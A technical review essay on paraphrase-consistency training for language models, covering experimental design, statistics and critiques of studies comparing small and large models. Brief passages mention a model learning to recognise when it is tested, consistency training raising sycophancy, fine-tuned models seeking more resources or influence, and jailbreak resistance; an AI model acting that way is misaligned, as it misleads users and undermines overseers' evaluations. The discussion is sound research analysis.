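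Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model so cautious that it avoids contradictions by saying little of use. They leave open when the training makes a model harmfully rigid. More speculatively, they say strong pressure to be consistent could lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise when someone is testing it. But they argue that a model that reliably describes its own behaviour should be easier to oversee. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can increase sycophancy.

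Pres and colleagues warn against training for consistency alone, and the experiments support them, since the model that Rahman and colleagues rewarded only for agreement collapsed. But the experiments also expose a weakness in Pres and colleagues' argument that consistency training has the advantage of working with behaviour a model can already produce. That behaviour may include sycophancy, in which case keeping the trained model close to the original would help preserve the sycophancy, whereas training on known correct answers would counteract it.

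Africa and Mani didn't test consistency training combined with correct answers, so their results don't count against that version of the proposal. The experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA provides some evidence for it, since rewarding both accuracy and agreement gave the highest accuracy and the highest agreement. None of these experiments tests whether consistency makes a model easier to oversee or gives it a stable representation of itself. They don't measure rigidity either, but a developer who already has paraphrases could do so with little extra work, since it requires only one edited version of each question.

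## Comparing small and large models fairly

A small model is much cheaper to run than a large one, so developers would gain a lot if consistency training could make it equally reliable across wordings. Comparing the small model before and after training can't show whether it does. Besides adding paraphrases, training often introduces a new prompt, gives the model more practice at the task and makes its answers longer. The large model might also improve just as much with the same training.

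### The arms of the experiment

An arm is one model tested under one set of conditions. A full comparison has eight arms, four for each model. The table shows invented scores for accuracy-corrected consistency.

| Condition | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, ordinary prompt | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Untuned, new prompt | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Trained equally long without paraphrases, new prompt | 0.76 | 0.89 |
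| Trained on paraphrases, new prompt | 0.82 | 0.93 |

When the training comes with a new prompt, such as an instruction to restate the question before answering it, the untuned models must be tested with that prompt too, because a prompt alone can narrow the gap between sizes. Wahle found that rewording the prompt raised median task performance by up to 5.5% for Llama 3 8B, but by only up to 2.8% for the 70B version.

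*How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a study of extracting merchant details from bank transactions, ran eight untuned models under two prompts and compared each with its fine-tuned version under the same prompt. The decoding settings and grader stayed the same throughout. The best untuned result was an F1 of 0.758 (out of 1), and fine-tuning raised it to 0.966, so the prompt can't explain the improvement. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), by contrast, the checkpoint, prompt template, serving software, numerical precision and decoding settings all changed along with the training. The fine-tuned models did far better, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from training.

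The third row is the training control, which uses the same questions, settings and number of steps as the paraphrase training, but only the original wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why such a control matters. The untuned Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests, a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice refused 62%, and a control fine-tuned on correct advice refused 79%. The control's 8-point drop was within the noise, but it suggests that about a third of the 25-point drop may have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the harmful advice.

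### Two versions of the gap closed

In the invented example, the small model starts 0.15 behind the large one. Training raises it by 0.12, so measured against the untuned large model the gap closed is

(0.82 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.70) = 80%.

If both models get the training, the gap shrinks only from 0.15 to 0.11, so the gap closed is

1 − (0.93 − 0.82) / (0.85 − 0.70) = 27%.

The 80% figure is useful to a developer who runs the large model without tuning it and wonders whether a tuned small model could replace it. A developer who will train a model anyway and has to choose its size needs the 27% figure, as does anyone who claims that training can substitute for size in general.

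Neither figure isolates the effect of the paraphrases, which raised the small model from 0.76 to 0.82, or 40% of the original gap. The new prompt and the extra practice account for another 40%. The developer with the large model could adopt the new prompt too, at almost no cost. If both untuned models use it, the tuned small model closes (0.82 − 0.73) / (0.87 − 0.73) = 64% of the gap between them.

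The comparison also depends on the scale. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the model's inconsistency, which falls from 0.30 to 0.18 for the small model and from 0.15 to 0.07 for the large one. The small model was twice as inconsistent as the large one before training and about 2.6 times as inconsistent afterwards, so the gap would have grown on a logarithmic scale like XParaCon's. A study should therefore publish the score of every arm so that readers can calculate the comparison they need.

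### A model design from robotics

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies, programs that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. One of them, OpenVLA, is a 7B Llama 2 model fine-tuned to output movements as tokens. For each set of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, OpenVLA learned ten tasks with one instruction each, and the standard test reuses those instructions word for word.

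The researchers trained OpenVLA further with LoRA on the same demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control model got the same training with the original instructions. The table shows each version's success rate on tasks that involve picking up the right bowl, and how many points that rate rose or fell when the instruction changed.

| Extra training | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Change | Change with withheld wordings |
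|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | −38.0 | −28.0 |
| Original instructions (control) | 82.8% | 50.8% | −32.0 | −26.4 |
| Paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | +2.0 | +2.0 |

Paraphrase training improved the change by 40 points, and extra practice accounts for only about 6 of those, based on the control. When the researchers repeated both kinds of training with a different random seed, the changes were −2.0 with paraphrases and −36.8 for the control. When they reran the baseline to measure noise, success moved by 2.0 points on these tasks and by 5.0 on a set of longer ones, far too little to explain the effect.

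The withheld wordings were more conversational than those in training, with polite phrases and filler words. This tests transfer, but only in a limited way, because the same language model wrote both sets of wordings and the ten tasks were the same. It doesn't show how the policy would handle new tasks or instructions written by people.

A policy that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by paraphrases. To check for this, the researchers gave the robot the instruction for a different task and counted how often it still completed the original one. OpenVLA did so 2.4% of the time before paraphrase training and 2.8% afterwards, so it still relied on the instruction. The same check helps when comparing weak and strong models. A stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, lost only 1.0 point from paraphrasing on these tasks, but it completed the original task 74.4% of the time with the wrong instruction,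 so much of its robustness may come from not needing the instruction.

The wrong-instruction test changes the meaning a lot, so a policy could pass it and still miss small changes. One of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases changed the task, though an automatic judge had accepted them. The control did worse on these than on the faithful ones (−40.2 against −25.9), as we would expect from a policy that noticed the change. The difference was smaller after paraphrase training (−1.9 against +4.9). This could mean that the trained policy is over-invariant or that the labels are too strict, and Li and colleagues do not settle which.

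On another set of tasks, both the weaker and the stronger policy were trained, each with a control. Both policies have 7 billion parameters, and OpenVLA-OFT also receives a second camera view and the robot arm's position, so the experiment doesn't compare model sizes. But it includes nearly all the experimental conditions that such a comparison needs.

| Policy | Extra training | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Points lost |
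|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 76.0% | 39.2% | 36.8 |
| OpenVLA | Original instructions | 78.0% | 34.4% | 43.6 |
| OpenVLA | Paraphrases | 78.4% | 74.4% | 4.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 100.0% | 89.6% | 10.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Original instructions | 97.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Paraphrases | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.0 |

The weaker policy with paraphrase training closes 124% of the gap in points lost to rewording, meaning it loses fewer points than the untrained stronger policy. It closes 85% of the gap when both policies have the training. For success rate on paraphrases, the figures are 70% and 56%. Paraphrase training removed most of the drop caused by rewording, but the weaker policy still succeeds about 18 points less often on the original instructions, so the 124% figure alone could wrongly suggest that the two policies are equally good.

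### What to hold equal and what to report

All arms should run on the same software, and each untuned model should first reproduce its published score. When Li and colleagues first ran OpenVLA, it succeeded 30.0% of the time instead of the published 84.7%. The cause was a modified software library that had the same version number as the standard one and produced no error message. With the standard library, OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time. If they had tested the untuned arm with the faulty library and the trained arm with the correct one, almost any training would have appeared very effective.

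Comparisons need to report answer length and computation because consistency training may teach a model to write more before it answers. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an 8B model that writes 500 tokens uses about as much computation as a 70B model that writes 57. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports words per correct answer, the total number of words written divided by the number of correct answers. In a paraphrase test, a stricter version would divide by the number of questions the model answers correctly in every wording.

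A model's reasoning setting can hide the effect of training. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was harmful, then asked questions that tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned model gave the safe answer 1.2 points less often than the control, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it did so 30.4 points less often. Researchers comparing model sizes should therefore test both models with reasoning on and off if the models have that option.

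Small and large models should be compared with the same decoding settings, at a temperature people will use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, because this changes what the test measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average accuracy is 67% at a temperature of 1 but 75% at zero, where it always gives its more probable answer. Temperature can also change consistency. A rewording that lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.55 to 0.45 makes little difference at a temperature of 1, but at zero it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

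The tester should also use the same grader and instructions for every arm. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring the choice of judge model and the phrasing of its prompt made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. For each arm, the tester should report accuracy and P_C alongside the corrected score. The tester should also report the share of unreadable replies, since fine-tuning often teaches a model the expected format, which can look like greater consistency.

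### Choosing the questions and wordings

None of the models being compared should help choose the test questions. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks that keep a question only if few models on a panel answer it correctly. Being on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on a coding benchmark and by 6.48 on MMLU. When a model's answer decides whether a question is kept, the filter keeps the question if the model gets it wrong and drops it if the model gets it right. On the coding benchmark, related models outside the panel also scored lower, though by only 0.66 points when half the panel came from their family. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had warned that a filtered test can be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter.

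RoParQ selects questions that a model answers inconsistently, then trains and tests the same model, which can also exaggerate the benefit of training. Suppose a model is inconsistent on 200 of 1,000 questions. After retraining with a different seed, it is again inconsistent on 200, but only 120 of them are the same. On a test made from the original 200, its inconsistency would fall from 100% to 60%, although the model is no more consistent overall. A training control would reveal this because it would show a similar fall. It would not correct the comparison between sizes, however, because the filter disadvantages the untuned large model less than the small one, so the original gap between them would still look too wide.

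The data should be split by question, so that no wording of a test question appears in training. Otherwise, the model may have learned the answer. The test wordings should also come from a different source than the training ones, because a model can overfit to the patterns of one paraphrase generator. Human wordings are best, since Srikanth and colleagues found that they differ more from the originals than machine paraphrases do.

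### Why five wordings of 500 questions are not 2,500 observations

A model that answers one wording of a question correctly will probably answer the others correctly too, so each extra wording adds less information than a new question would. Treating repeated measurements as independent is an error known as pseudoreplication. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the standard correction. With n questions and m wordings of each, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

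nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two wordings of the same question. If the answers are scored only as right or wrong, ρ is the same number as the accuracy-corrected consistency over distinct pairs. The more consistent a model is, the less an extra wording therefore reveals about its accuracy.

Suppose the scores in the invented example come from distinct pairs. The untuned small model scores 0.70, so its 2,500 answers are equivalent to about 658 independent ones (2,500/3.8). The tuned large model scores 0.93, so its answers are equivalent to about 530. If the small model's accuracy is 80%, its 95% margin of error is ±3.1 percentage points, about twice the ±1.6 points that 2,500 independent answers would give.

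The correction can be much larger when there are many variants. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Correcting for this raises the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

Li and colleagues' robot experiment has the same structure, with 25 attempts at each of ten tasks. The 95% interval for the 38-point loss runs from 31.2 to 44.8 points if the unit of analysis is the attempt, and from 21.6 to 53.2 if it is the task. The effect of rewording differed greatly between tasks, raising success from 84% to 92% on one and lowering it from 72% to 16% on another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of correction, so even the wider interval may be too narrow, though the loss is still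 far too large to be chance.

### Paired comparisons and intervals

Since every arm answers the same questions, the arms should be compared question by question. Some questions are hard for every model, and taking the difference between two arms' scores on each question removes much of that shared variation. If the two arms' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of questions. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, points out that applying the design effect for separate groups to such a comparison widens the interval when it should be narrowed.

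For accuracy or P_C, the tester can calculate the difference between two arms on each question, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. Accuracy-corrected consistency and the gap closed have no value for a single question, so they need a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats. Keep all five wordings and the answers from every arm together with each question.
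2. Calculate the consistency of each arm on this new set, then both versions of the gap closed.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The share of the gap closed is unreliable when the original gap is small. Suppose the gap is 0.04, with an interval from nearly 0 to 0.08, and training raises the small model by 0.03. That gain could be 38% of the true gap or several times its size. Li and colleagues leave a similar ratio blank when its denominator is below 10 points, and the same rule is sensible here.

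The claim that a small model "matches" a large one also needs a bound on the remaining difference, because a test with too few questions often misses a real difference. Suppose the tuned small model scores 0.82 and the untuned large one 0.85, with a 90% interval for the difference from −0.01 to 0.07. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the small model could still be 0.07 behind, nearly half the original gap. Kaplan reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval, which here would be ±0.07. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept. To reliably detect a difference half as large, a test needs about four times as many questions.

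### Repeating the training

The bootstrap over questions treats each trained model as fixed, but retraining the same model can give a different result. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the seed, and its average scores on Greek reasoning questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they were trying to interpret.

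Models with similar overall scores can also give different answers to the same questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On a set of yes/no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two versions gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. Consistency should therefore be calculated separately for each trained model and then averaged over seeds.

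Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds each arm needs to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level:

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 seeds per arm, which they couldn't afford. In the invented example, the tuned small model is 0.03 behind the untuned large one. If its consistency varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the formula would give three seeds per arm, and with 0.03 it would give 21. The untuned large model needs no seeds, which makes the comparison behind the 80% figure cheaper. The 27% figure requires training the large model several times as well, and a study that can afford only one such run should say so.

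## Whether fine-tuned small models match large ones

Choi's RoParQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, is the most direct test of whether consistency training can make up for size. In his results, all three small models he fine-tuned still trailed the larger model from the same developer on general knowledge. One was ahead on math, but it had been ahead before the training. Choi nevertheless concludes that small models reached consistency "comparable to much larger pre-trained models" after fine-tuning.

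### How Choi built the test

The questions come from four existing benchmarks: MMLU and ARC, which have general-knowledge and science questions with four options, and CommonsenseQA and MathQA, which have questions with five. Choi removed questions that came with a passage, had a blank to fill in, were longer than three sentences or had fewer than ten words. This left 13,068 general-knowledge questions and 18,542 math questions.

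Two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote one paraphrase of every question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight random orders, giving 24 answers per question. Choi kept a question only if Llama was right in all eight orders for exactly one or two of the three wordings. About 24% of the general-knowledge questions and 39% of the math questions passed this filter. Of these, he set aside 470 general-knowledge questions and 1,071 math questions for the final test.

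The filter requires only slight inconsistency. If Llama was right 8, 8 and 7 times out of 8 on the three wordings, the question stayed in, although one wrong answer under one order is weak evidence that wording had an effect.

Choi then trained the smallest model in each of three families with LoRA, using a single random seed. Choi used the same prompt in training and in the final test, instructing the models to restate the question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the same option was still correct.

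### Results

The table shows each small model before and after training, followed by its larger relative, which Choi did not train. A higher XParaCon score means that accuracy varies less between wordings.

| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | General knowledge, XParaCon | Math, accuracy | Math, XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 2.186 | 73.8% | 1.924 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 79.8% | 2.629 | 68.5% | 2.316 |
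| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 3.219 | 86.3% | 3.114 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 2.663 | 34.4% | 2.728 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 73.5% | 2.854 | 40.5% | 2.617 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5% | 3.121 | 89.9% | 3.435 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 2.848 | 94.2% | 4.489 |
| Qwen3 4B, tuned | 82.1% | 2.920 | 95.1% | 4.856 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6% | 3.136 | 93.5% | 4.034 |

On general knowledge, fine-tuning closed 43% of the consistency gap between Llama 8B and Llama 70B on XParaCon's logarithmic scale. In terms of the average standard deviation of accuracy between wordings, Llama 8B fell from 0.220 to 0.162, compared with 0.107 for the 70B model, which closed 52% of the gap. The corresponding figures are 42% and 46% for Mistral, and 25% and 27% for Qwen. After fine-tuning, Llama 8B's accuracy still varied about 50% more between wordings than the 70B model's, and Llama 8B was less consistent than Mistral 7B and Qwen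 4B were before fine-tuning.

The math results differ between the three families. Llama 8B became more consistent and closed 33% of the gap on the logarithmic scale, but its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. That drop is too large to be explained by chance in which 1,071 questions were in the test, though Choi calls it minor. Mistral 7B became more accurate and less consistent. Its consistency may have fallen partly because a model with 34% accuracy gets more questions wrong in every wording than one with 41%, so its answers have less room to vary.

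Qwen 4B is the only small model that beat its larger relative, and it did so both before and after fine-tuning. Choi suggests this may be because its developers used distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs. The 30B model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the comparison is less uneven than the names suggest. Among the ten untuned models, Qwen 4B came second on math consistency, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Choi's text gives second place to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

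### Which way the flaws push

The filter puts the untuned Llama 8B at a disadvantage, so almost any change to that model could raise its score. The results show signs of this. Before training, Llama was 8 points more accurate than Mistral 7B on general knowledge, which should have helped its XParaCon score, but it was clearly less consistent. Its gain from training was also more than twice Mistral's.

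This exaggerates the gap closed. Suppose the true gap is G and training really raises the small model's score by g. If the filter lowers only the untuned small model's score, by x, the measured share is

(g + x) / (G + x),

which is higher than g/G whenever the training closes less than the whole gap. If training had really raised Llama's score by 0.191, as it did Mistral's, and the filter explained the other 0.252, the true figure would be 0.191/0.781, or 24% instead of 43%. The results for Mistral and Qwen are better evidence because neither model took part in the filtering.

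The filter may also explain some of Llama's lost accuracy on math. It kept only questions that Llama got right in all eight orders of at least one wording, which helped raise the model's accuracy from about 57% on the full set to 73.8% on the test. A retrained model wouldn't keep all of that advantage.

The change of prompt probably favours the tuned models too. On general knowledge questions, the ordinary prompt asks for the answer and then the reasoning, while the new one asks for a paraphrase before the answer. Choi didn't test the untuned models with the new prompt, so we can't separate its effect from that of the training. In Wahle's experiments, better prompts alone moved Mixtral, another open model, above a Llama model that had been ahead of it. But Fu and Barez found that asking a small model to reword a question can also make its answers worse, so the new prompt might have hurt the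 untuned models.

Leaving the larger models untuned probably flatters the small ones too, because a tuned 70B model might have moved further ahead.

The paraphrases raise several problems:

- **Changed meanings:** Choi takes Llama's similar accuracy on all three wordings as a sign of quality, but he reports no separate check of meaning. On math, Llama scored 59.7% on the original questions and 53.8% on Gemini's versions. The filter will tend to keep questions with a paraphrase that changes the correct answer. They count most against a strong model that notices the change, which makes the gap between sizes look too small.
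- **Same writers in training and testing:** The tuned models may have learned the style of Gemini's and Claude's paraphrases. This would exaggerate their gains.
- **Writers among the models tested:** Claude had the best consistency score on general knowledge and Gemini the third best, and each may find its own wording easier. This could distort their ranking but has little bearing on comparisons within the Llama, Mistral or Qwen families.
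- **Writers who saw the answer:** This makes a change of meaning less likely, but it may also let hints into the wording. Either would make the models look more robust than they would be with real users.

XParaCon doesn't correct for accuracy, which rose on general knowledge in all three small models. If the average deviation shrinks in proportion to √(A(1 − A)), where A is accuracy, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced Qwen's deviation by 3.8%, and the actual reduction was 4.9%. Mistral's predicted reduction was 4.0% and its actual reduction 12%, while Llama's were 2.9% and 26%. On this assumption, higher accuracy explains most of Qwen's improvement but little of Llama's.

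Choi gives no confidence intervals. If the deviation varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.15, as it plausibly does, the standard error of an average over 470 questions is 0.007, which is as large as Qwen's entire improvement on general knowledge. Llama's improvement of 0.058 is too large to be sampling noise, though training with a different random seed could have changed it.

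The paper's limitations section mentions none of these problems. It says that the benchmark covers only English multiple-choice questions, that the study used only supervised fine-tuning, and that much larger open models remain to be tested.

### Training both sizes

A few other studies give small and large models the same kind of training. They agree that it can narrow the gap in consistency, but not on whether the gap closes. (*Flip-Flop Consistency* can't help here, because it trained only two models, both with 3 billion parameters.)

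Older models show the closest match between sizes. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, trained the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 on 700 tasks and tested them on 56 others. Each test task had ten rewordings of its instructions, all applied to the same item. GPT-4 judged whether pairs of answers agreed.

| Training | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
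|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 79.6% | 57.4% | 71.5% |
| Original instructions | 70.9% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Reworded instructions | 77.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Reworded instructions, then preference training | 83.0% | 83.9% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

When both sizes are fully trained, the gap between them shrinks by 94% for Vicuna and disappears for Llama 2. The second row is a control for training because it used as many examples as the third. In that row, ordinary fine-tuning was enough for the smaller Llama 2 to outperform the larger one. Before tuning, both Llama 2 models mostly failed at the tasks, and their answers shared almost no wording with the reference answers, so much of the original gap probably reflected how badly each one failed.

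For Vicuna, ordinary fine-tuning closed only 37% of the gap, so the reworded instructions and the preference training seem to have made a real difference. However, preference training was an additional stage, and the control didn't get an equivalent amount of extra training. The models are also much closer in size than those in RoParQ, where Llama 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model.

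Models that were equally consistent sometimes differed in quality. On ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording follows the reference, the fully trained Llama 2 models scored 0.281 at 7B and 0.350 at 13B. The two Vicuna models scored nearly the same, at 0.410 and 0.419.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared models further apart in size. They trained base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task, changing the prompt template but not the examples. The table gives the average ROUGE-L score with the worst template for each dataset.

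| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 |
| One template, five times as long | 0.354 | Not tested | 0.242 | Not tested |
| Several templates, one per batch | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 |

Training both sizes on several templates closed 88% of the gap between the small and large Qwen models and 58% of the gap between the Llama models. Part of the Llama narrowing came from a drop in the larger model's score. Longer training on one template accounts for about a third of the small Qwen's gain and a fifth of the small Llama's.

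Both small models still trailed the large ones when scores were averaged over all templates. The gap narrowed from 0.120 to 0.090 for Qwen and from 0.160 to 0.111 for Llama. So even the small Qwen had caught up only on its worst-case score.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis that covers much of the same work, also measures how much the score on each example varies between templates. With the best training method, this variance was about 0.06 for the small models, while the best results for the large ones were below 0.03. The thesis describes the differences between methods as real but small compared with the effect of model size. A model's score on its worst template can improve while its scores on individual examples still vary widely between templates, because the template that fails often differs from one example to the next.

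In these experiments, the researchers updated every parameter in the small models but used LoRA for the 8B ones. They also left the output layer of Qwen3 8B untrained, and the thesis warns against relying too heavily on that model's results. Better training might have put Qwen3 8B further ahead of the small Qwen.

### Familiar and unfamiliar wordings

Fine-tuned small models may match large ones only on wordings similar to those in their training data. The best evidence comes from guard models, which check whether another model's response is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained a small and a large model from each of three families to give all paraphrases of a response the same safety score. Each model's target score came from its own scores, so the method needed no human labels.

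They measured how often at least one paraphrase switched the verdict between safe and unsafe. The table shows the average of their rates for responses the model first rated unsafe, ambiguous or safe. The new styles include legal language, Shakespearean English and pirate talk, none of which appeared in training.

| Family and sizes | Test paraphrases | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, tuned |
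|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard, 1B and 8B | Ordinary | 50.9% | 18.2% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA Guard, 1B and 8B | New styles | 63.1% | 42.2% | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B and 8B | Ordinary | 28.4% | 15.2% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B and 8B | New styles | 54.9% | 41.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B and 9B | Ordinary | 35.0% | 6.5% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B and 9B | New styles | 52.3% | 30.5% | 45.5% | 26.0% |

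On ordinary paraphrases, every tuned small model beat the untuned large one, and two of the three also beat the tuned large one. On the new styles, the tuned large model was ahead in all three families. The small Granite model easily beat its untuned relative on ordinary paraphrases but fell behind it on the new styles.

These rates are imprecise because the models rated few responses as unsafe, yet that group counts for a third of each average. The study also had no control trained without paraphrases. Fewer switches don't guarantee a good guard model, since both tuned ShieldGemma models were right only 49% of the time on a separate safety test. Still, the small models' advantage on ordinary paraphrases disappears in both families that showed it, which suggests that these models had partly adapted to one style of rewording.

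### Larger models and neighbouring tasks

None of these studies trained a model with more than 13 billion parameters on paraphrases, so they can't show whether a tuned 8B model would match a tuned 70B one. Some research on related kinds of robustness includes larger models.

Irpan and colleagues used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They trained Gemma 2 models to respond to these prompts as they would to the plain request. On one test, this cut the jailbreak success rate from 54.4% to 2.1% for the 2B model and from 71.3% to 3.5% for the 27B model. On a second test, the two models ended at 16.8% and 17.4%, well within each other's margins of error. But the small model didn't have to catch up with the large one, because it was already more resistant before training.

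Training can also help a large model more than a small one. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026), a study of whether models give in to persuasion, fine-tuning made the 72B version of Qwen 2.5 substantially more resistant than the 7B version. If paraphrase training worked the same way, applying it to both sizes would widen the gap between them.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to produce outputs with specified probabilities, using a single prompt template, and then tested them on four versions of the prompt. For four of the larger models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the average error, measured as distance from the requested probabilities, varied by at most 0.06 between versions. For Qwen3 1.7B under one of the two training methods, it ranged from 0.53 to 1.10. The larger models were therefore robust to new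 wordings without being trained on them, but the smallest models were not.

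## Whether consistency shows understanding

Researchers often take paraphrase consistency as evidence about whether a language model understands what it reads. They use it in two opposite ways. Here is the argument from inconsistency:

1. Anyone who understands a question gives the same answer to its paraphrases.
2. Language models often give different answers to paraphrases.
3. So language models don't understand the questions.

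And here is the argument from consistency:

1. A model gives the same answer to paraphrases, although their words differ.
2. The best explanation is that it responds to their meaning, which is what they have in common.
3. So the model tracks meaning.

There is plenty of evidence that models answer paraphrases of a question differently. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that 15% to 30% of questions drew more than one answer. One argument is that such inconsistency shows a lack of understanding. Wahle makes a version of the opposite argument, from consistency, when he writes that competently expressing one meaning in many forms indicates some representation of that meaning. Neither argument works as it stands. If both did, a paraphrase test would settle whether a model understands.

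### People are inconsistent too

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and 72% chose it over a gamble. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it. Each person saw only one version, but if the groups were alike, at least half of the people (72% − 22%) would have chosen differently under the other wording, and nobody concludes from this that they didn't understand English. Survey researchers have documented similar effects for decades, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026).

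A defender of the argument from inconsistency could reply that these are matters of preference, and that "saved" and "die" draw attention to different things, whereas someone who knows the capital of Wales will say Cardiff however the question is worded. This is plausible, but testing it requires a human baseline, and no study seems to have given people and models the same paraphrased factual questions. The closest comparisons have conflicting results.

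*Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) gave language tasks to five native speakers and changed the order of the sentences or the markers that label them. Depending on the task, people gave the same answer 92% to 100% of the time. On the hardest task, they were right only 59.3% of the time but changed their answer in only 8.1% of cases when the order changed, so they must have repeated at least four-fifths of their errors. This suggests that people can be very consistent even when they are wrong, though the changes did not include rewording the questions.

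*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines something closer to paraphrase. In a study with 490 participants, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, whichever action the question asked about. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Do you report your colleague?" and "Do you keep quiet?", which amounts to making two opposite decisions. People did not show the bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* suggests that the models may lack reliable moral reasoning, which is a mild form of the argument from inconsistency.

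Other failures look more human. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found framing effects and seven other biases known from psychology in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that the errors of more capable models increasingly match common human fallacies. If a person can make an error despite understanding, the same error can't by itself rule out understanding in a model. The habit of saying no is better evidence against understanding, because people who understand the questions don't share it.

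### Knowing the answer and failing to give it

A model can fail to use knowledge it has, much as a person can fail to recall a name they know. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) studied models that had the numbers they needed to compare two things but used a shortcut instead. High any-correct accuracy on questions that are hard to guess also suggests that a model has knowledge it can't always retrieve.

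This defence needs limits, or it could excuse any failure. A wrong answer counts as a lapse only if other evidence shows that the model has the knowledge, such as a correct answer to another wording of the question that it is unlikely to have guessed. Even then, the evidence shows only that the model knows the fact, and it may still not have understood the wording it got wrong.

The same paper says that equivalent phrasings would produce identical behaviour in a "perfect world model", but understanding comes in degrees. A student can follow a question about fractions when it concerns pizza but not when it concerns probability. If we change the first premise to say that better understanding makes wording matter less, the argument becomes much more reasonable, but it then supports only the conclusion that the model's understanding is incomplete.

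### A test that uses the model's own paraphrases

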